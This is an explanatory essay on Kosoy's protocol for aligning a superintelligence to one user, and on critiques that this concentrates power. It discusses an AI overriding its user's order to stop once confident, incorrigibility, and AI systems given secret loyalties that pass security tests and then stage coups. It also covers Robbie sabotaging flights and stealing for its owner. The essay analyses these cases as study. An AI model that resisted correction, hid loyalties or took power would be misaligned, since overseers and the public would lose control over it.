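# Aligning a powerful AI to one user, and the objection that this concentrates power

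## What it means to align an AI to one person

AI alignment is the study of how to build an artificial intelligence that serves the ends people want it to serve. Much of the field works on methods, such as training, testing and tools for looking inside a model. Whose ends the AI should serve is a separate question, and it matters most for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every task. Such a system could rearrange the world around whatever aim it had. The term *alignment target* covers whatever an AI's makers build it to serve. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists "something to align to" among the ingredients of its research, meaning a well-defined function that scores how good an AI's outputs, or states of the world, are.

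Some proposals would align an AI to one identified person, the *user*, or to a small team. The clearest example is a protocol by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. Critics object that it would give a few people unchecked control over everyone else. Defenders reply that a good user already cares about others, and that a group can replace the single user. Both arguments depend on what exactly the AI would adopt from the user.

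### Five possible targets

Suppose Dana, the mayor of a small town, tells a very capable AI to drain a nearby marsh. She wants to stop its mosquitoes from spreading malaria. She is also fond of the herons that nest there, but she has forgotten about them for the moment.

| Target | What the AI does about the marsh |
|---|---|
| One person's instructions | Drains it, because Dana said so |
| One person's values | Ends the malaria and keeps the herons, perhaps by treating the mosquitoes, because Dana would rank that outcome highest |
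| A group's values | Weighs Dana's wishes against those of the other townspeople, such as the farmer who wants the land |
| Humanity's extrapolated values | Works out what people would want for the marsh if they knew more and had thought longer |
| A moral standard | Does what the standard requires (say, the least suffering for every creature that can suffer), even if nobody in town wants it |

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed humanity's extrapolated values as a target for alignment, which he called *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. Aligning an AI to a group adds overhead even in theory. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* models alignment as a task in which N agents, including humans, must reach approximate agreement on M objectives. Nayebi proves that once either number is large enough, no amount of computing power or rationality removes the overhead.

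An AI "aligned to its user" can mean one that obeys the user, Dana, or one that pursues her values. The two would usually behave much alike, but they differ when Dana is mistaken. An obedient AI depends on Dana to know what to ask for. If she foolishly orders it to drain a marsh, it drains the marsh, and if she tells it to stop, it stops. An AI that pursues her values treats her words as evidence of what she wants, so it may decline to drain the marsh. It may also act without being asked, and it stops on command only when stopping serves her values as it has inferred them.

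Alignment researchers use the word *corrigibility* for an AI's readiness to let people correct it, redirect it or switch it off. Some designers build that readiness into the AI's goals. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* proposes a design with strictly ranked goals, including deference to humans and a working off-switch. Another goal penalizes irreversible loss of options, so the AI scores worse if it keeps the switch working but kills everyone who could press it.

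Kosoy, by contrast, considers corrigibility a rather unnatural concept and therefore hard to formalise. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she counts an AI as aligned to the extent that it maximises the expected value of the user's *utility function*, judged by the user's own beliefs. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In Kosoy's account, the AI starts from the user's beliefs but then sees more evidence, so it can come to know more than the user and make better decisions.

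### Kosoy's protocol, step by step

Kosoy called the first version PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. She renamed it Physicalist Superimitation (PSI) in 2023 and has since renamed it Computational Superimitation (COSI).

*Superimitation* means inferring an agent's goals from how it acts and pursuing the same goals much more effectively. Most work on learning goals from behaviour aims only to match the person, or to beat them only by being less erratic. Kosoy points out that an observer can infer a utility function exactly only from a perfect agent, and a perfect agent leaves no room for improvement. With an imperfect agent, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out whatever the imitator gains by acting better. The imitator therefore needs some definite advantage. Extra sensors and actions would be one, but Kosoy prefers superior computing hardware, which lets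 the AI run calculations faster than the user, or do ones the user never could.

The AI does not know in advance what world it is in. It holds many hypotheses about the world, each with a starting probability that is higher for simpler hypotheses. For each one it goes through these steps:

1. List every agent that exists in the world if the hypothesis is true.
2. Find the user among those agents.
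3. Drop the hypothesis if it contains no user, or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the *policy*, a complete plan of what to do in every situation, that has the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses. Within each hypothesis, it counts the utility of that hypothesis's user. (Kosoy adds an optional round of bargaining between the candidate users of different hypotheses.) This specifies what the AI should optimise, but nobody yet has an algorithm that would let a real machine approximate it.

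**Listing the agents.** In most theories of AI, an agent's hypotheses concern its own inputs, such as the next frame from its camera. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes an AI whose hypotheses instead describe the world from what she calls a bird's-eye view. The AI searches that world for places where its own code is running, and expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. This matters for the protocol because the AI's hypotheses can then include Dana herself, rather than only patterns in its inputs that look like her.

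To find Dana, the AI needs to know which programs the world is running. Programs here include the computation that a brain carries out. The test, from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, is roughly whether the physical world would look different if a program had given a different answer. Suppose a program answers 0 or 1. If both answers lead to the same probability distribution over physical outcomes, nothing in the world depends on the program, and it may not be running at all. If the two distributions have no overlap, it must be running. In between, the probability that it is not running can be at most one minus the total variation distance, which measures how far apart the distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI then looks among the running programs for those that behave like agents, using a measure that also identifies their goals.

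The AI has to identify its user among many agents, including animals, other AIs and several billion people. Kosoy proposes starting the AI in a room with the user. The user can see everything the AI outputs, such as the characters on a terminal, and a camera lets the AI see much of what the user does. Each therefore affects the other quickly and directly, in a causal loop that the AI has with nobody else in its early history. Kosoy defines the user as whoever is at the other end of that loop. The definition doesn't refer to a name, a job or a legal title, so the choice of who sits in the room determines whose values count.

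This depends heavily on what is in the room. Kosoy warns that the room must contain no other agent, and that the threshold for counting something as an agent must be right. Otherwise, she writes, there is a risk of an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleporter.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed a stranger way for an AI to end up with the wrong user, which Kosoy retells to Filan. Intelligent beings in some other universe could run a simulation of the AI and its surroundings. If the AI frames its hypotheses around its own inputs, the ordinary explanation of those inputs carries a heavy complexity penalty, because it must specify where in the universe the AI sits and how physics turns into pixels. The simulation may have a shorter description. If it is a hundred bits shorter, the AI will consider it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, and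 from then on the simulators control what the AI expects to happen and could use one false prediction at the right moment to push it into something irreversible.

In PreDCA, the AI was supposed to discard any hypothesis in which an agent behind its creation was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. In PSI, Kosoy relies more on the conjecture that two agents who reason from the bird's-eye view, start from similar assumptions and share most of their evidence should come to similar beliefs. Because the AI watches the user closely, simulators who want to fool it must simulate the user too, which gives the user as much reason as the AI to suspect a simulation. Kosoy states this informally. It also requires the user to reason in roughly the way the theory describes, and she leaves open whether users do.

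### How the AI infers what the user wants

Machines already infer people's preferences on a small scale. *PREDICT*, by Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, presents a method for inferring one user's preferences from their interactions, because language models tend to infer broad, generic ones. Those preferences help personalise an assistant, whereas the utility function inferred in Kosoy's protocol becomes the AI's entire purpose, so it matters far more that the inference rule is right.

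The idea behind the rule is to look for a utility function that the person serves unusually well and that is also simple. How well an agent G serves a utility function U is the measure g:

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*) ]

Here G* is the policy the agent really follows, and π is a random policy from some baseline collection. The probability in the formula is the chance that a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent does. If that chance is one in two, g is 1. If it is one in a thousand, g is about 10. A high g means that the agent's conduct would be a remarkable coincidence unless it were aiming at U. (Kosoy and Appel write the definition with losses, where lower is better, so their inequality points the other way.)

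The symbol ⌈G⌉ marks which agent is meant, because some goals, such as "my own happiness", refer to whoever holds them. If Dana has this goal, an AI that copied it word for word would seek its own happiness instead of Dana's.

The inference rule, in the form that appears in *PreDCA*, an explanatory post on the protocol, is

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*) ]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". K(U) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the utility function, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. By the definition of g, the right-hand side equals 2 raised to the power g(G | U) − K(U), so each extra bit of fit doubles a candidate's weight and each extra bit of complexity halves it.

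Suppose Dana makes ten decisions, each between two public health measures, one of which prevents more malaria. The better measure is sometimes the first and sometimes the second, with no pattern, and Dana picks it every time. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of choices, and the baseline treats them as equally likely. The complexities below are invented.

| Candidate utility function | Policies that do at least as well | g | K | Weight 2^(g − K) |
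|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less malaria is better | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 4 | 64 |
| Exactly these ten choices are best | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 12 | 1/4 |
| Everything is equally good | all | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

"Less malaria" gets about 99% of the total weight. Dana doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. If she gets one of the ten decisions wrong, and all ten matter equally, eleven policies do at least as well as hers: her own, the nine others with a single mistake, and the one with none. Her g for "less malaria" falls to about 6.5, but that goal still gets roughly 89% of the weight.

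The candidate "exactly these ten choices are best" is harmless here, but a candidate like it becomes dangerous over a lifetime of choices. A commenter on *PreDCA* noticed that with an even-handed baseline, the AI might conclude that a person's utility function is "act exactly as this brain would act". Describing a brain takes a very large number of bits, so this copycat function is very complex, but its complexity is fixed. With enough decisions, its g exceeds that complexity and keeps growing. Dana's real values fall behind because she is fallible, so some policies always serve those values better than hers does.

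A baseline that favours simple policies fixes this. If Dana's exact behaviour takes n bits to describe, the baseline gives it a probability of at least about 2^-n. The copycat's fit therefore can't much exceed its complexity, and its score stays near zero. Kosoy builds this into her 2023 version of the measure, which replaces the probability with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent. One can read the result as the number of bits in the agent's description that help make it an agent.

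Another commenter on the post thought that the rule misses the "extrapolated" part of CEV. Happiness could mean certain chemical states of the brain, or it could mean the fuller notion a person would endorse after long thought, which would exclude a brain in a vat on a drip. An average person's behaviour serves both notions about equally well, so the rule gives more weight to the chemical one because it is simpler. The objection is sound to the extent that the behaviour does serve both equally. But a policy includes what a person would do in situations that never arise, and the policy of someone who would refuse the vat scores badly on the chemical notion. The objection still applies to values that Dana would reach only after reflection and that nothing in her present policy reveals.

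Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that behaviour essentially does not determine a utility function, since any behaviour fits some suitably contrived function. Kosoy thinks the complexity penalty answers them. She conjectured that if the same policy is ideal under two utility functions, the two must agree in all that matters locally, up to a change of scale. The conjecture turned out to be false as stated, though she thinks other versions may be true. So it is still unsettled whether even an ideal agent's behaviour determines a unique utility function.

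Kosoy answers the complaint that humans are too muddled to have utility functions by saying that calling an AI "safe" or "good" already assumes people have more or less definite values. She compares this to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though it is not perfectly well defined, because it is unclear exactly which particles belong to the sun. That seems a fair defence of the approximation, but it leaves open how much the AI's choices would vary with the approximation's details. An AI that optimises very hard might make small differences large.

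### Why only the user's past counts

The AI superimitates the user only as she was before it began to influence her. The same causal analysis that identifies the user also determines when that influence began.

If the AI served Dana's wishes as they stood at each later moment, it would have an incentive to change her, by persuading or drugging her into wanting what is easy to supply. Using her past wishes as the target avoids this, because tampering with the present Dana doesn't change the score her past self would have given.

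The restriction loses less information than one might expect, because an agent in this theory is a program, and a program fixes a response to every input, including inputs it never receives. Dana's program at launch therefore already determines how she would respond to offers that nobody has made her. Several programs can be equivalent descriptions of the same person, and Kosoy suggests that the AI choose between them by simplicity.

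The drawback is that the AI gives no independent weight to values Dana forms after launch. If she comes to care about frogs at sixty, the AI takes that into account only to the extent that the earlier Dana wanted her later opinions to matter.

### From all human precursors to one user

In the first statement of PreDCA, the AI was to follow an aggregate of the utility functions of all its human precursors. A *precursor* is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. This includes the programmers, anyone who could have cut the power, and the programmers' great-grandparents, who could have declined to have children. Kosoy noted that the precursors might include every human who ever lived, as well as some hominids. They do not include a child whose birth depends on what the AI does.

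She then proposed a refinement that picks out the user. The AI would consider what would happen if it acted at random, then measure how much information about those actions reaches each agent's observations and how soon effects come back to the AI. The user is roughly the *nearest* precursor, the one for whom this round trip is shortest. The refinement excluded dead people and made the protocol rely somewhat less on the part that had to tell humans from other precursors.

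By 2023 the main description no longer used the precursors and relied on the loop in the room instead. Kosoy assumes a single user there for simplicity and leaves groups "as an exercise to the reader". In a footnote, Kosoy speculates that the exercise may be unnecessary, because the AI might itself arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation.

Kosoy dropped the many precursors for design reasons, but she settled on exactly one person because one is the easiest number to start with. The theory of agents doesn't require a single person. Still, the steps she has written out are for one person, and the AI discards any hypothesis in which it finds two.

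### The state of the work

Kosoy expects the protocol to begin as an informal model, then become a toy model that is rigorous but makes unrealistic assumptions, and then a model that people could conceivably build in a utopian scenario, such as one where all other AI progress has stopped and they have a century to do the work. In 2023 she placed it at the informal stage. It is still there in late 2026, and nobody has built it.

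The largest known flaw was in the underlying theory, which originally required that an agent never regard a world as worse for running more computations. In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy explains that this always makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome. Many people can imagine fates worse than death, and an AI that models its user this way would get such a person's values wrong. Kosoy later sketched a solution, and Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) sets out new definitions without the requirement. The theory is now called Formal Computational Realism.

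Most of the work is on foundations that would serve many protocols. Kosoy's undated funding request, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes a two-person laboratory, Kosoy and Alexander Appel, that spent about $400,000 in the preceding year and wanted to hire a third researcher. The main research topics are learning theory, agents that reason about their own computations, and interactions between several agents. The request mentions PSI as "one candidate approach" to an alignment protocol, and it raised no money. A further paper on the foundations, about sequence prediction, followed in April 2026. Kosoy hopes that people will eventually build a superintelligence on COSI or some descendant of it, but only once the theory is much more developed and its assumptions have held up under extensive checking.

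## The objection: one person would hold unchecked control

If Kosoy's protocol works as she intends, the AI finds Dana in the room, infers her values correctly, and pursues them with abilities that nobody else can match. The values of Dana, a small-town mayor, then shape the world for some eight billion other people, who didn't choose her for this and can't remove her.

Critics often put the objection as a single complaint about power, but it contains at least five claims, which need different answers:

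1. A ruler with such an AI would no longer need anyone's cooperation.
2. Nobody could recall the AI once it was running.
3. The people who try hardest to become the user may be worse than average.
4. Living at another person's mercy is a wrong in itself, even if that person is kind.
5. A prize this large gives people a reason to race and fight for it.

Assuming the user is kind answers only part of the objection. It sets aside doubts about who would get the position, since those are doubts about whether she would be kind at all. The loss of other people's cooperation matters less under a kind user, because she would seldom give anyone a reason to refuse. The other three claims hold even if she is perfectly kind. She could be mistaken, or the AI could misread her. Other people would still be at her mercy. Rivals who doubt her kindness, or who want something different, would still have a reason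 to get the position first.

### Power without helpers

People who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate, and when enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. During the August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union, the commando unit Alpha declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, the company worries that AIs could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks.

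*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, describes three ways in which one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves for a while, and use the systems' superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody can stop them. The report is mainly about single countries, but it suggests that similar dynamics could let someone take over the world.

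Kosoy's protocol would produce an AI loyal to only one person, which is also what makes the first of those routes work. Under the protocol, though, the loyalty would be open, and it would be to Dana's values rather than her orders.

Power could also concentrate without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar describes an elite with AI so capable that law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes no longer constrain the elite much, although they still formally exist. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) applies a similar idea to civilian control of the state, where officials still sign the decisions but the AI infrastructure determines which ones they can carry out. The paper draws on the political scientist Milan Svolik, who explains why rulers both need and fear their armies. Replacing the army with AI makes the state stronger, but the ruler then depends on the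 AI systems and the companies that provide them.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that announced the Forethought report, argues that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI, since they can't easily use humans to keep it under control at the same time. That would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. This risk gives a would-be ruler some reason to hesitate, but Dana wouldn't face it if Kosoy's protocol worked. If the protocol inferred her values slightly wrongly, however, no staff would be left to notice and object.

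Human cooperation may give less protection today than the events of 1991 suggest. Nohle (2026), in *Reforming Military Obedience*, cites research in which ordinary people tend to err on the side of obeying orders, even when they have no legal duty to. But even if most soldiers obey, a coup can fail because one regiment stays in its barracks, and a plotter who can't predict which regiment will refuse may never try. AI soldiers that share one set of goals would remove both the refusals and the plotter's uncertainty about them.

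*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated power does not establish catastrophe by itself, and that anyone raising this objection must explain both how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. If a superintelligence serves one person, it is fairly easy to explain why correction fails, because the AI could outplan any court, army or electorate that tried to correct it. It is harder to explain how the power becomes harmful, because that depends on what the person wants and how well the AI has understood it.

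### No recall

When Kosoy first described PreDCA, she listed "inherent incorrigibility" as one of its weaknesses. Once the AI is confident enough that it has found the right people, it defers to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires.

A small example shows why confidence has this effect. Say the AI has a plan for the marsh. If it has understood Dana correctly, the plan is worth 10 to her, and if it has misunderstood her, the plan costs her 20. It can go ahead, or it can let her decide. Dana is a sensible judge but gets one decision in twenty wrong. (All the numbers are invented.)

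| How sure the AI is that it has understood her | Expected value of going ahead | Expected value of letting her decide |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.00 | 8.45 |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.49 |

At 90% confidence, the AI does better by asking Dana. At 99.9%, it goes ahead whatever she says, because her occasional errors are a bigger risk than its remaining doubt. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) works out the general case. In its model, an AI has a reason to let a human switch it off as long as it is uncertain what the human wants, and that reason gets weaker the more mistakes the human makes.

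The confidence in the table is the AI's own, so an AI that is confident and wrong behaves the same way as one that is confident and right. Kosoy thinks good interpretability tools, which let people see what a model is computing, would ease this concern. She would also combine the protocol with what she calls the Hippocratic principle, a safeguard against catastrophic mistakes the AI makes out of ignorance. Both would make the AI less likely to start out with a serious error, but neither gives people a dependable way to correct it later if it is confident and disagrees with them.

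Everyone else has even less control than Dana. If the farmer wants the AI to stop, it gives his objection exactly the weight that Dana's utility function assigns. "Unchecked control" is a slightly misleading name for what Dana gets, because the AI acts on the values she had at launch and can overrule her later order to stop if those values favour carrying on.

A human dictator can be frightened, bribed, persuaded or overthrown, and eventually dies. None of this is true of a superintelligence's utility function. The result could be *lock-in*, a state in which the values that steer the future can no longer change. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks readers to imagine Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists would be glad to see slavery gone, but most of them would still be disgusted by interracial marriage. If someone had run the protocol on a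 kind and progressive person in 1800, it might have preserved that disgust permanently, unless the person's values already included a strong enough wish to be corrected.

This claim is also a problem for the alternatives. Yudkowsky forbids his programmers to adjust a running CEV to suit themselves but lets them shut it down: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He also considers a "Last Judge", someone who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. But he accepts that the AI must at some point be irrevocably in motion. Unlike the one-user protocol, CEV has an exit that doesn't depend on one person's values. The system is supposed to replace itself or shut down if humanity, knowing more and having thought longer, would not want it. This offers some protection against bad values at the start, but not against an AI that is wrong about what humanity would want.

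### Who would become the user

Kosoy's protocol does not test the user's character. Someone has to choose the user, and the candidates will not be a random sample of humanity.

Even a small number of bad candidates could matter. Suppose one person in a hundred would use a superintelligence cruelly, and such people are twenty times as likely as others to seek the position and get it. The chance that the user is one of them is then about 17%. These figures are again made up, and the result depends mostly on the factor of twenty, without which the chance would be 1%.

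Studies of who wants power show that it can attract dishonest people in some places and honest people in others. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students in Bangalore to roll dice in private and paid them according to the scores they reported. Students whose scores were suspiciously high were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar test in Denmark for *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019) and found that the more honest students preferred the public sector. One plausible explanation is that a job attracts dishonest people when they can make a good living from dishonesty in it, which they mostly can't in Danish government jobs. If so, the role of sole user is likely to attract dishonest people, because it offers an unscrupulous candidate more than any job in history. But the role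 might instead go to a researcher unknown outside the project who would much rather someone else did it.

This is a claim about probabilities, so evidence about people could strengthen or weaken it. How people behave once they have unchecked power is a related but separate matter. The claim is also the easiest of the five to do something about, at least in principle, because a careful selection process or a lottery would weaken the link between wanting the position and getting it.

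### A kind master is still a master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom is the absence of domination, so a person can be unfree even when no one interferes with them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the interests and opinions of the person affected.

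Pettit's standard case is a slave whose kindly master never beats him and lets him do whatever he likes. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, the slave is free as long as the master's mood lasts. Pettit thinks this is plainly wrong, because the slave can do as he likes only because the master allows it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he proposes an "eyeball test", by which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

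The farmer fails the test even if he does well under Dana's rule. Her AI may leave him his land, his vote and a marsh free of malaria, but only because her values happen to favour his having them. If they didn't, nothing he did could make the AI respect his wishes. Anthropic's constitution lists related questions for judging whether power is legitimate, including whether someone gained it by a fair process, whether it is subject to meaningful checks, and whether they acted openly. None of these is about how kind the holder is. If the townspeople openly elected Dana to sit in the room, she would do well on process and openness but would fail on checks as soon as the AI was running.

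Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who defend the older view of freedom, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. If a master is almost certain never to interfere, the slave is almost entirely free in that respect. Part of Pettit's answer is that people under a master protect themselves by flattering him and watching his moods, and someone who has to do this isn't free even if it works. But flattering Dana is pointless once the AI is running, because only her past values count, so the farmer has no need to bow to her. The wrong that remains is dependence itself, without the grovelling that makes it so ugly in Pettit's examples. I think this is still objectionable, but less so than the comparison with slavery suggests.

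Another difficulty is that domination may be impossible to avoid. Thomas Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that any sufficiently large group of citizens could gang up on any individual, so by Pettit's standard nobody has ever been free. A superintelligence that served everybody would have the same capacity to interfere with each person as one that served Dana. Pettit can still distinguish the two, because he doesn't count interference as domination when the people subject to it share equal control over it. But control has to mean more than having one's values consulted. If the protocol read the values of eight billion people on launch day and then never deferred to any of them again, each would have had some influence over the outcome, but it's hard to see how they would control it.

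Yudkowsky sees this problem. He thinks one advantage of CEV is that humanity never hands its destiny to "an external god, even a humane external god", and he expects people's direct votes to count for more as they grow wiser. He adds that such a god would be better than being dead. That seems right, so the argument from domination is a strong reason to prefer a shared arrangement when one is available and about as safe, but a much weaker reason to reject Dana's control if the alternative is extinction.

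### A prize worth fighting for

If an AI will serve whoever controls it, everyone has a reason to get control first or to stop the person who does. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this race. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it is as good as the team's own.

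Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival overtakes if the first is larger, which happens when *es* is greater than Δ. So the most safety the leader can afford is

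*s* = Δ / *e*

or full safety, if that comes to more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6. At 0.3 or below, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

The choice of alignment target affects enmity, *e*. Enmity is high if each team would build an AI for its own leader, because the losers would live under someone else's values. If all the teams would build the same AI, for everyone, a team loses little by coming second. In the formula, enmity depends on what rivals think a world under the user would be worth to them, not on how kind she actually is. The model is very simple. Teams also race for money and glory, which a shared target wouldn't remove, and rivals would have to believe the promise of a shared target. Still, the model shows how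 a fight over whose values count can raise the risk of an outcome nobody wants.

### Why the makers' values should not decide

Yudkowsky made the argument about fighting in 2004, as one of several reasons for his programmers not to write their own values into the AI. He says they are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it is fair for him to own the world. Other people wouldn't want the programmers to listen to Dennis. They would probably prefer that the programmers listened to them, but Yudkowsky says he will delete their names from any advice before he reads it. The advice therefore has to be a general rule, and few people would suggest that the AI serve whoever is at the keyboard.

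Yudkowsky then supposes that al-Qaeda's programmers are building the superintelligence, and that they are clever enough to succeed and sincerely afraid of ruining the future. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, because they wouldn't do it. The best advice is probably to distrust their present opinions, work out what they would think if they knew more, and include everybody in the calculation. The programmers ask in turn what they would tell an atheistic American Jew in their position, and arrive at much the same advice. Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow it himself, since he is presumably as blind to his own worst errors as they are.

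The objection applies to a kind user as well. A correspondent suggested to Yudkowsky that a rare individual's vision might be a better goal than the collective one. He replied that somebody would have to define "wise" and "kind" to pick that individual, and that if the programmers did so, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". Besides, the best people alive might not be good enough. If the AI has to work out what they would want after further growth, why not do the same for everyone?

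Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that no ethical theory has the support of a majority of philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and anyone who fixes the future by their present convictions is taking an enormous risk. He also argues that spreading influence over the outcome is fairer than letting the programming team impose its own vision, and that it gives people less reason to fight over who builds the AI, which makes it easier to cooperate on building it safely. In place of the al-Qaeda programmers, he imagines a member of the Taliban debating a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Each expects that people who knew more and thought longer would agree with him, so both could accept CEV without giving up hope of total victory. Bostrom also proposes a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity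 and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

These arguments work best on people who already want to be fair; Dennis could hear them all and still want the world for himself. Yudkowsky accounts for this by excluding projects run by people like Dennis, and those too incautious to suspect themselves of error, before asking what the remaining AI projects would agree on. He also concedes that programmers who choose CEV would still greatly influence the future through how they define it, and that humanity's extrapolated wishes could turn out badly. If 80% of people were selfish even after reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declines to add a bill of rights to prevent this because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

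The case against using the makers' values also applies only if the builders could align the AI to a fairer target. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents CEV as a target for a very advanced AI only if one is extremely confident of being able to align it on complicated targets. Trying for a fair target and missing may be worse than hitting an unfair one.

### Orders and values

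The Forethought report is mostly about people who use AI to carry out their plans, whereas Kosoy's AI would act on what its user values, whether or not the user has a plan. Each part of the objection still applies to Kosoy's AI, but in a different form.

| Claim | An AI that obeys its user | An AI that pursues its user's values |
|---|---|---|
| She needs no helpers | She can order a coup | The AI can take power without an order, if her values favour it |
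| Nobody can recall it | She can stop it, and others can put pressure on her | Nobody can stop it if it is confident, including her |
| Bad people seek the position | The danger lasts as long as the AI runs, since a thief or a successor can take over the controls | The danger ends at launch, when her values are fixed |
| Others live at her mercy | They depend on what she decides next | They depend on what she valued at launch |
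| People fight for the prize | They can fight before launch and after it | They have to fight before launch |

An AI that pursues its user's values is safer in some ways than one that obeys orders. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and a wiser Fred would be horrified by the plan. An obedient AI would kill Steve, while an AI that serves Fred's considered values would leave him alone. Kosoy's protocol would probably fall between the two. It looks for a simple goal that explains Fred's whole pattern of behaviour, so it should discount a single outburst, but if hatred motivates much of what Fred does, the AI might count it among his goals.

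An AI that pursues the values Dana held at launch also won't change if power later corrupts her. Many rulers have started out decent and got worse, and an obedient AI would get worse along with its user. Kidnapping Dana or guessing her password wouldn't let anyone steal the AI either.

The drawback of aligning an AI to its user's values is that it can act on them without her orders, with no human being between the values and the result. An obedient AI does only what its user thinks of and is willing to say aloud, and people can still argue with her, shame her or vote her out. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that once AI systems run the economy, the government and the military, their goals will be the main force shaping the future, so a few people who chose those goals could end up making all the important decisions.

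## The reply that a good user already cares about others

Defenders of a one-user AI answer that the user's values already include other people. Dana wants the malaria gone partly so that the farmer's children stop falling ill, and that wish is as much a part of her utility function as her wish for a quiet house. If Dana is kind, an AI that pursues her values will look after the townspeople without anyone having to write it a moral code or list the people it must protect.

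Kosoy has made this argument about people who don't exist yet. In a discussion of AIs with many users, she proposed that only people alive at launch should count as users. She wrote that if these people want later generations treated well, later generations have nothing to worry about, because that wish is part of the existing people's utility functions. With a single user, the same reasoning would also have to cover everyone else alive.

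She thinks most people's true values put some weight on others' happiness, but spread it very unevenly. She accepted the researcher Wei Dai's point that giving others a little weight hasn't stopped people from committing atrocities in the name of morality. She also thinks people's values are largely genetic and fixed, and that moral reflection mostly changes which values they profess. If that's right, a candidate's speeches are poor evidence of the values the AI would find.

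### A loyal AI with a selfish owner

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, that pays attention only to the preferences of its owner, Harriet. She has agreed to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her twentieth wedding anniversary, so Robbie frees her evening by arranging a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell grants the defenders' main point that if Harriet were scrupulous and altruistic, Robbie would never do this, because she wouldn't want it to.

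He worries about a Harriet who doesn't care about others. Her robot, Robbie, might steal from online bank accounts to make her richer. Making her legally liable for the damage, as dog owners often are, would only teach Robbie to steal undetectably. Much of its harmful behaviour would be legal anyway. It would push into queues at the supermarket and walk past someone having a heart attack so that her ice cream didn't melt. Legislators would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes. A sadistic Harriet would be worse, since Robbie would look for ways to hurt people and report back for her to enjoy.

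Russell concludes that a loyal AI is hard to make work unless it also considers other people's preferences. But nobody would buy a robot that weighed everyone's preferences equally. It would tell its hungry owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia needed its help more. He therefore thinks the robot needs some loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to what she paid.

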